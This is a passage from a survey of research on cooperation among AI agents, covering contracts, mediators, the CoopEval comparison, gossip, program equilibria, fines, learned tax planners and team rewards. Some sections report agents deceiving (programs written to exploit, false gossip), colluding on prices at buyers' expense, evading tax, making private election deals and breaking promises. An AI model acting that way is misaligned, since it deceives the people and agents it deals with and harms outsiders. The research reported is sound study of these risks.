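Ordinary training worked in the simplest games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers suspect that proposers settled on a contract before the group had learned how to play under it. Their remedy, MOCA, splits training into two phases. Agents first play under randomly drawn contracts and learn what each contract is worth to them. Their play then stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

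With MOCA, the group's total reward reached the optimum in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In the three larger games, MOCA matched or exceeded the total reward of a single controller trained on joint reward, and it beat gifting and separate training. The only exception was Harvest with two agents, where apples were plentiful and separate training did best. The central controller is a weak baseline for large groups because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The researchers wrote the contract templates by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

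Mediators raise the different problem of how to treat agents that choose not to use them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can defect on an outsider without hurting the agent it represents, because defecting is that agent's best reply anyway. In other games, punishing an outsider can also hurt the agents the mediator represents. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a booking platform that punishes a diner who chooses independently by sending everyone else to the same restaurant.

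Under the Pareto Mediator, each agent submits an intended action and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator then searches for actions that raise the delegating agents' total reward without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, two delegating agents that both submit "defect" get 2 points each. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector. Delegating is therefore safe in any two-player game, but not always in games with more players.

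McAleer and colleagues tested both kinds of mediator in a two-agent Cleanup game in which agents could delegate for a whole episode. The agents always learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator, and their rewards rose well above those in the original game. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. Early in training, an agent that delegated usually did so alone, and the resulting punishment left both agents with little reward.

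With three or more agents, one that stays out can profit from the cooperation of those that delegate to a mediator. Suppose three agents can each contribute one point to a pool, which doubles and is split equally. If all contribute, each gains 1 point. Now suppose a mediator contributes on behalf of those who delegate whenever at least two do. If two delegate and the third keeps its point, the two gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The third agent has no reason to join, because it would then gain only 1.

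Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by having the mediator contribute less often when only some agents delegate. If it contributes only 75% of the time when two agents delegate, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The mediator learns these probabilities by trial and error alongside the agents, under two constraints. An agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by delegating.

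In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, agents almost never cooperated without a mediator. When they had one, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it cooperated 98% of the time when both agents delegated. Constraints on the mediator made little difference there, but they were essential in larger public goods games. With an unconstrained mediator, groups of ten delegated 16% of the time and earned 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a constrained one, they delegated 96% of the time and earned 0.83.

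Longer commitments also helped. In a three-player game lasting several steps, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could withdraw after every step and 0.99 when they committed for ten steps. Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best joint policy is obvious, so these results concern whether agents will join a mediator and don't show that it can find a good plan in a complicated environment.

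Agents needed more outside help to learn to use reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) in which each Q-learner had to learn how to judge others' actions. Anastassacos and colleagues sustained cooperation by adding agents that did not learn and having the learners also play against themselves. Smit and Santos supplied the rule for judging others and let agents learn only how to act on those judgments. When agents could also see which group a partner belonged to, unequal outcomes could arise even though agents cooperated.

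### CoopEval: the mechanisms side by side

Contracts between language-model agents have been studied since at least 2023, when Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the workshop paper *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to test mediators on language models and the first to compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts directly.

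They used four single-round games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the common example.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep one point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that many points. Otherwise the lower player gets its number plus 2, and the higher player gets the lower number minus 2. Each gains by undercutting the other until both name 2.
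- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A player that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

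Under repetition and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. One reputation variant showed the partner's own past rounds. The other, higher-order variant also showed the past rounds of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediators and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal, a vote selected one, and the agents then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

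The table puts every result on a scale where 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all agents cooperate. The last column is explained below.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
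| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time, including the two that answered without extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Li and Shirado's results had suggested that reasoning causes defection, but newer models evidently defect without it, at least when told to maximise their own points.

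The averages hide large differences between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, and Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A contract can therefore raise the group's total while leaving one signatory worse off than it would be without the contract.

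The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to more successful models. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it. This drives out the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removes those that cooperate poorly, and the survivors reach almost full cooperation. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second most successful model and ended as the second least successful, because its early success depended on the initial mix of partners.

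The simulation suggests that cooperation can survive competition once a mechanism is in place. But it changes only how common each model is, so no one can retrain a model or design one to abuse the mechanism. It also assumes a large population in which models meet each other in proportion to their shares. In Huynh and colleagues' single group of six, by contrast, imitation favoured the model that contributed less.

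CoopEval has no results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which appear in other experiments described above, or for later generations. It tested GPT-5.2 only at low reasoning effort.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

In theory, all four mechanisms should be able to produce full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, adding mediation or contracts creates a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the preferred payoffs. They prove the same for repetition and higher-order reputation when another round is likely enough. In each proof, everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome, and if anyone deviates, the others go back to the original equilibrium.

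The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it doesn't rule out bad ones. If every agent always defects and refuses every contract, no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Whether agents escape this outcome depends on what they expect one another to do. The mechanisms differ in how much reward an agent gives up by trying.

Suppose an agent in the common example expects its partner to defect. To start cooperation in a repeated game, it has to cooperate at least once, which earns it 0 points instead of 1. With changing partners it gives up the same point, and the benefit has to come from strangers who read its record and decide to reward it. Delegating to a mediator loses it no points, because the mediator defects if the partner doesn't delegate. Proposing a contract loses it no points either, and after both sign, the agent no longer needs to predict its partner.

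The models' behavior fits this explanation. In the first round of the reputation games, models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. A judge model found concern about other players' intentions in 58% of the explanations that models gave under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms. Models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so cooperating brought little reward.

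Higher-order information could help agents tell a punisher from an ordinary defector, but the Standing rule behind the theorem needs the complete history, and the agents saw only three rounds. Cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium. In the common example, a defector gains only 1 point and loses up to 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points if the defection stays visible for three rounds. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's because the equilibrium may rest on threats that agents would have no reason to carry out.

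Models may also handle long records badly. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, reputation tended to work better with shorter histories. It also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Neither setting had much effect on how well repetition worked.

Contracts and mediators also had the advantage that the group needed only one good design. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating could not hurt them. After selection removed such models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

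### Gossip in place of a shared record

Reputation worked much better in an experiment where agents told one another what had happened. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. No pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to severe criticism. Later donors can read all the messages before deciding whether to give.

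Zhu and colleagues proved that truthful gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game if the discount factor is at least c/b. In the common example, where c is 1 and b is 2, the threshold is one half, the same as with repetition. If agents know when the game will end, or if only the two participants learn what the donor did, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

The table gives the share of decisions in which donors gave, in endless games with a discount factor of 0.99.

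| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three results are uncertain because they varied greatly across the five runs. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly did not give even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some of the other models kept giving. This fits Downes and colleagues' conjecture that models that reason better follow the stated payoffs.

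To test the effect of dishonest gossip, the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience. The researchers also replaced each message with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even after being told the meaning, some models did worse than with full messages.

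Each of these populations ran on one model, whereas CoopEval mixed six and used more complicated games with a lower chance of continuing. The difference in results therefore can't be attributed to gossip alone. A fair test would add messages to CoopEval's reputation games.

### Agents that read each other's programs

An agent could also commit by publishing the program that will choose its action. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by replacing only its own.

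Suppose both players in the common example submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Both get 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1 point. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a single round. But two programs that behave identically would defect on each other if their code differed by one character. More flexible programs have to work out what the other will do.

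Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising familiar labels. Strategies that act at random were harder to predict.

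They then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play each other. Over ten rounds, the agents revised their programs after reading the opponent's previous one. Some agents were told to deceive when it was to their advantage. These agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit the opponent, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. Agents told to avoid deception added countermeasures.

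An accuracy of 88% means about one program in eight was misread, and the prediction task used existing strategies, none of them written to mislead a reader. Publishing code commits an agent only if that code makes the agent's decisions. A language model's parameters are too numerous and opaque for a partner to read in this way, so the model would have to write a short program and let it act in its place.

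### Do the conditions hold outside a game?

In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, an agreed payment changes the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent can break a contract. Enforcing a contract between deployed agents would require something like a third party holding the money in advance. Cooperation remains the better choice only if the 1.5-point payment reaches the cooperator more than two thirds of the time. Someone must also be able to establish who defected, which is easy in a matrix game and much harder when the damage appears long after the act.

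**Persistent identity.** Reputation fails if an agent can discard a bad record. If agents trust newcomers, a defector that takes a new name after every round earns 3 points each time, while an honest agent earns 2. Deterring the defector would require a penalty of more than 1 point for each new name. Distrusting all newcomers would also work, but it would hurt honest ones too. Even a fixed name may mislead if the owner replaces the model behind it. CoopEval avoided these problems by giving every agent a permanent number.

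**A trusted third party.** In CoopEval, software carried out the winning mediator's plan exactly, and no agent had to judge whether the mediator was honest. A real mediator might favour a client or misjudge what the agents want. McAleer and colleagues tested the effect of incomplete knowledge of preferences using Yelp restaurant ratings. A Pareto Mediator that knew only part of the diners' preferences still did better than the original game, and much better than a central planner with the same information, because diners could choose for themselves. This protection depends on agents being free to leave and able to tell when the mediator serves them badly.

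None of the mechanisms accounts for harm to people outside the group. In CoopEval's version of the traveler's dilemma, two competing sellers each choose a price, and full cooperation means that both choose the maximum. Contracts raised the score in that game from 0.06 to 0.71, which benefits the sellers at their buyers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

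## What can norms, penalties and taxes do in larger groups?

Contracts and mediators need the agents' consent, and in a large group some may refuse and still benefit from what the others do. Norms, penalties and taxes can apply to every member, including those that did not agree to them. A norm is a rule of behaviour that a group upholds by rewarding agents that follow it or punishing those that break it.

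### A fine, and the question of who imposes it

In CoopEval's public goods game, three players have one point each, and each point contributed returns half a point to every player. A player who contributes therefore ends up with half a point less than if they had kept the point, whatever the others do. The table shows one player's payoff with and without a fine of 0.6 points for keeping the point.

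| Other players contributing | Contribute | Keep, no fine | Keep, fine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| One | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Any fine above 0.5 makes contributing the better choice in every row. The threshold rises if a larger group splits the same returns. With 30 players sharing a pool that grows by half, a contributor gets back only 0.05 points, so the fine must exceed 0.95.

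A reward of 0.6 for contributing would change the choice just as well, but it would require handing out 1.8 points in every round in which all three complied. Once everyone complies, a fine requires only monitoring. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner, trained by reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma, that first rewarded cooperators and then switched to penalising defectors as cooperation spread and the total reward grew large.

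So far an outside authority has collected the fine. Suppose instead that a player can give up 0.2 points to reduce another player's score by 0.6. Players A and B contribute and C does not, which leaves A and B with 1 point each and C with 2. If A punishes C, A drops to 0.8 while B keeps 1. In a single round neither A nor B has reason to punish C, so C can expect to go unpunished.

Now suppose there is one more round, and punishing C would make C contribute in it. A and B would each gain 0.5 from that contribution. If A does the punishing, it nets 0.3, while B gets the full 0.5 without punishing. Each would therefore rather leave the punishing to the other, which is called second-order free-riding. If punishing took 0.7 points from the punisher, neither would do it alone, even though C's contribution would give the two of them 1 point in total.

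One MARL method, *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), avoids the second dilemma by making punishment a rule of the environment that does not reduce cooperators' payoffs. In a deployed system, somebody would still have to pay for the monitoring.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motive to punish and let them learn which behaviour to punish. Agents could fire a beam at others nearby. A first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removed it for 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score. Whenever one agent had the chance to fire at another, every agent could see the situation and whether the first agent fired.

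Each agent used these records to train a classifier network to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted punishment and lost twice that amount for punishing when it did not. Unlike inequity aversion, the method does not require agents to see one another's rewards.

The researchers compared these agents with ordinary learners that had the same beam, in two games. In the first, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. The group does best by planting mostly one colour, but its members disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents concentrate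 on cleaning one kind.

The agents with classifiers earned more in both games, even after subtracting the penalties they received. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. Beam hits stayed about the same in that game and rose in the other, so the gain came from better-aimed punishment.

Agents did best when information about punishments was public, but those that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves still beat ordinary learners. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's return rose early and then fell back, possibly because agents rarely see the forbidden behaviour once everyone avoids it, which leaves few examples to train on.

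The method does not distinguish good norms from bad ones. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishing reinforced themselves. The games also made violations easy to spot, since each agent's colour showed the work it had last done. The bonus for punishing changes an agent's reward, so a selfish owner could leave it out and rely on other owners' agents to enforce the norm.

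### How pointless rules can support useful ones

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested whether an arbitrary rule could help a group learn to enforce a useful one. Eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay made it very hard for agents to work out which berry had caused the drop.

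The groups trained under one of three conditions:

- **No rule.** An agent could fire a beam that cost it 20 points and its target 35, with nothing to gain from doing so.
- **One useful rule.** Eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour visible to the others. Whoever hit a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15.
- **One useful and one silly rule.** Eating a certain harmless berry marked an agent too.

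Without a rule, the groups never learned to avoid the poison. Throughout training, groups with both rules avoided it better than groups with only the useful rule. Early on, having two forbidden berries led to more violations, which gave agents more practice at recognising and hitting marked agents. Both kinds of violation look the same to the punisher, so practice with one helped with the other. Later, agents under two rules ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents under one. Some groups with one rule, but none with two, also relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, which loses the group 55 points each time.

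Enforcement offset much of the benefit. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, and the silly rule raised that total only in the middle of training. The experiment also does not test second-order free-riding, because the environment rewards the punisher.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had given a different argument for silly rules, based on information. An agent deciding whether to stay in a group needs to know whether the others enforce the rules. If an important rule comes up once in a hundred encounters and a silly one comes up once in ten, a newcomer can learn this much sooner by watching whether the silly one is enforced. In simulations, groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse after agents wrongly began to doubt that others would punish violations. The burden has to be small because every agent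 bears it when following and enforcing the rules.

### A planner that learns taxes

In the experiments with berries, the designers fixed the size of the penalties. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a central planner to set income taxes. In its game, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Agents differ in how much they earn from building, and work lowers their utility. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each income bracket, and the game shares the revenue equally among the agents.

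The agents learn to maximise their own utility after tax, and the planner learns to maximise a measure of social welfare given how the agents respond. Each side's problem keeps changing as the other learns.

The three-player game shows why this is unstable. If nobody contributes and a planner introduces a fine of 0.6, every payoff immediately drops from 1 to 0.4. Payoffs rise to 1.5 only after the players have learned to contribute. A planner that judges the fine too early will drop it, and the players will never learn to respond to it.

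Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. The agents first learned to work without taxes, then faced increasing taxes that were still largely random. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps, because it failed to improve when it started too soon. Even with these precautions, social welfare fluctuated widely early in training.

They compared the planner with no taxes, with a version of the US federal schedule, and with the Saez formula, a standard result in economics that derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula. In the open-map version of Gather-Trade-Build it did better:

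| Measure of social welfare | Gain over Saez, 4 agents | Gain over Saez, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | more than 8% | more than 2% |
| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers gave the Saez formula the best setting they could find, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gains. The formula assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect another agent's income. But in the game, a higher tax on the best builder made it buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the agents that sold them.

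### Language models as planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both levels, the workers and the planner, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Up to 100 workers, each with a described job and outlook, chose how many hours to work, and the planner adjusted US tax brackets. Neither level updated any parameters. Instead, the planner adapted to recent results and the best tax schedule so far, which were included in its prompt, and the workers adapted to a record of what had happened.

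With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over US rates, while a schedule found by searching around the planner's solution raised it by 114%. With three brackets and fully rational workers, a Saez schedule also beat the planner. The paper's abstract describes an improvement over Saez solutions, but the planner did worse in both of these comparisons. The results show that a small model can get close to a good policy without training for the task.

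The workers needed time to adapt here too. The planner reached 90% of the best welfare found when a tax year lasted 128 steps, but less than two thirds when it lasted 8 or 16.

Simulating a policy before adopting it can help a language-model planner. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a model that simulated the effects of its tax proposals before choosing one scored about 6% higher than the same model choosing directly, with or without an epidemic in the scenario. The planner's goal was economic output, and the gain was also measured in a simulation.

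### Institutions written as software

MAS researchers usually write the rules in advance. In a normative multi-agent system, obligations, permissions and prohibitions are explicit data that software can check. An electronic institution also provides the means to apply them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two well-known tools for building one. Designers use ISLANDER to specify the roles, rules and order of interaction, and AMELI passes messages between agents at run time and applies sanctions. An interaction consists of scenes, and each scene permits certain messages from certain roles.

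There are two ways to uphold a rule, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, and enforcement detects and punishes it. A small institution for the three-player game could use both:

1. **Entry.** A, B and C join as members, and each deposits 1 point. A separate program has the role of monitor.
2. **Contribution.** Every member has an obligation to contribute 1 point before a deadline. In this scene, members may send only a contribution or a request to be excused. C sends a message declaring that the round is over, which only the monitor may do, and the software blocks it. That is regimentation.
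3. **Detection.** The deadline passes without a contribution from C. A and B now have 1 point each and C has 2, not counting deposits. The monitor records a violation.
4. **Reply.** C may show that it tried to pay and that the transfer failed. It sends nothing.
5. **Sanction.** The software takes 0.6 points from C's deposit, so C ends with 1.4, less than the 1.5 it would have had by contributing.
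6. **Return.** C's deposit is down to 0.4, too little to cover another fine. C must top it up before the next round.

No member has to decide whether to punish, so second-order free-riding does not arise. But the members still depend on the monitor, because with a fine of 0.6, a member does better by contributing only if the monitor catches more than five in six violations.

The software could also have collected every contribution automatically. This works for payments that pass through it, but not for work whose quality it can't measure. Automatic collection also rules out justified exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys designs in which agents know the norms and can choose to break one in certain circumstances, sometimes after weighing the likely sanction.

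Researchers have begun to build such institutions for language models. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a "governance graph" that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed to counter market collusion. A fixed program monitors market signals, and a second one raises the penalty in steps.

### Will language models pay to enforce rules?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with no goal set in their prompts. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, an agent could then spend a token from a separate allowance to give another member 1 token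 or take 3 away.

Each agent gets 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. The figures for people come from a 2006 experiment with the same design, and the share of people in the sanctioning group is from that experiment's final rounds.

| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
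| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

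The reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less. o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases, and it often wrote in its explanations that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. Models that more often joined the sanctioning group tended to contribute more, but they chose their own group, so the table can't show that sanctions caused the difference. All the o3-mini agents at medium reasoning joined the sanctioning group but gave only about half their tokens.

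People mostly punished, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward here only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens. That probably explains why o3-mini at high reasoning earned less than agents that never contribute. That setup and o1-preview were each run only once, and all of these models are now old.

Appointing an enforcer avoids the need for volunteers. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave one agent in a group of five a budget for rewards and punishments. They report that a manager raised the share of Grok 3 agents contributing anything from 16% to 100%, and of Qwen Plus agents from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But only the groups with managers could communicate in this comparison. In a separate test, communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%,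 so it may account for most of the effect.

A fairer comparison used mixed groups that could talk both with and without the manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, which was inclined to free-ride, and by only half a point in the one mix without Qwen.

### Who sets the rules, and how agents game them

Which rules a planner should choose depends on how it measures welfare. In Gather-Trade-Build, the Saez tax always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such rankings depend on agents responding only through the actions the designers modelled.

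Agents did find ways around the taxes within those actions. High earners learned to shift income between years. Suppose the tax rate is zero on the first 40 coins of yearly income, 40% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above 160. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 96 in tax. If it earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, it pays 60. The learned schedules had a similar dip in the rates above 160 coins. Agents did not shift income this way under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

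Agents in that game could not hide income. If designers let them, some agents may evade tax altogether. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and Shami (2025) in which agents driven by language models began to evade tax, even though the enforcement side was also learning.

When a group elects its planner, a majority can use its votes to benefit itself at the expense of the others. In one of Karten and colleagues' runs, three workers elected a planner every year. Two of them repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

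Paying an enforcer also changes what agents do to get the job. When Seyedin and colleagues added a salary for the manager, five of the six models offered private deals around elections, up from two. Most models broke more of their promises about contributions when punishments were anonymous. Elections did little to correct a bad manager, since groups of a single model re-elected theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 8.3% of elections.

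## How can a team with a shared goal avoid shirking and poor coordination?

A company that owns all the agents in a group doesn't need fines or taxes to align their interests, because it can give every agent the same reward. But a team with a shared reward can still fail, because its members may be unable to tell whose work earned the reward, or may choose actions that don't fit together.

### What a shared reward leaves unsolved

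Suppose agents A, B and C review software. Module X has four faults and module Y has two, and one reviewer finds every fault in a module. The team's reward is the number of faults found. If A reviews X, B reviews Y and C does nothing, each agent receives a reward of 6, and the learning algorithm reinforces C's idleness as strongly as A's work.

Larger teams make the problem worse. Suppose ten agents each add 0 or 1 point to the total with equal probability. One agent's choice changes the total by 1 point, while the other nine make it vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The agent therefore needs many episodes to learn that its choice affects the total.

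Poor coordination is a separate problem. Without C, the team does best if A and B take different modules, but it makes no difference who takes which. If both choose at random, they review the same module half the time.

A team can also get stuck. Suppose a third module, Z, has ten faults that only two agents working together can find. A and B currently find six faults in X and Y. If A alone moves to Z, the total drops to two, so neither agent moves, although the team would find ten faults if both did.

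### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

The difference reward addresses credit assignment. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent's contribution:

D_i = G − G_(−i)

| What the agents do | Team result | A's difference reward | B's | C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviews X, B reviews Y, C is idle | 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| A and C review X, B reviews Y | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

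C no longer earns any reward for being idle or for duplicating A's work. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises agent i's difference reward by one point also raises the team's result by one point. A bonus for each fault an agent finds would not guarantee this, because B could earn more by repeating A's work on X than by reviewing Y.

When A and C both review X, each has a difference reward of zero, but the team would find four fewer faults if both stopped. Difference rewards therefore measure the effect of changing one agent at a time and do not divide the team's total among the agents. They also do not solve the coordination problem in the example with module Z, since A gets 4 for staying on X and 0 for moving to Z alone.

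A counterfactual baseline uses the team's average result over the actions an agent might have taken, instead of its result without the agent. Suppose B reviews Y, and A chooses X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time. The team finds six faults if A chooses X and two if A chooses Y, so A's baseline is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The advantage is +1.2 for choosing X and −2.8 for choosing Y. COMA, a MARL method from 2018, trains agents on advantages of this kind.

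COMA uses a critic to estimate what the team would have scored if A had acted differently. The critic is a network that receives all the agents' actions during training and predicts the team's reward. After training, the agents act on their own observations and no longer need the critic. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, lets agents learn from information they won't have after training. It also lets them develop shared conventions that may fail with an unfamiliar partner.

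### Training language models on one team reward

A language model's action is a whole message, so a critic would have to evaluate an enormous range of possible actions. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGRPO, a method that does not use a critic. The agents attempt the same task several times, and a reward function scores each joint result. Each agent's advantage is that score minus the average across the attempts. If two agents' four attempts score 2, 4, 4 and 6, both agents receive +2 for the last one, even if only one of them did well.

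In the coding test, two small models worked without communicating. One wrote a helper function, and the other wrote the main function that was supposed to use it. The table shows the share of unit tests their programs passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set of problems chosen because they can be divided.

| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
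| One 7B model, untrained for the task | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| One 7B model, trained | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two untrained 3B models, working separately | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two untrained 3B models, one after the other | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two untrained 3B models, one round of discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| Two 3B models with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B models with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

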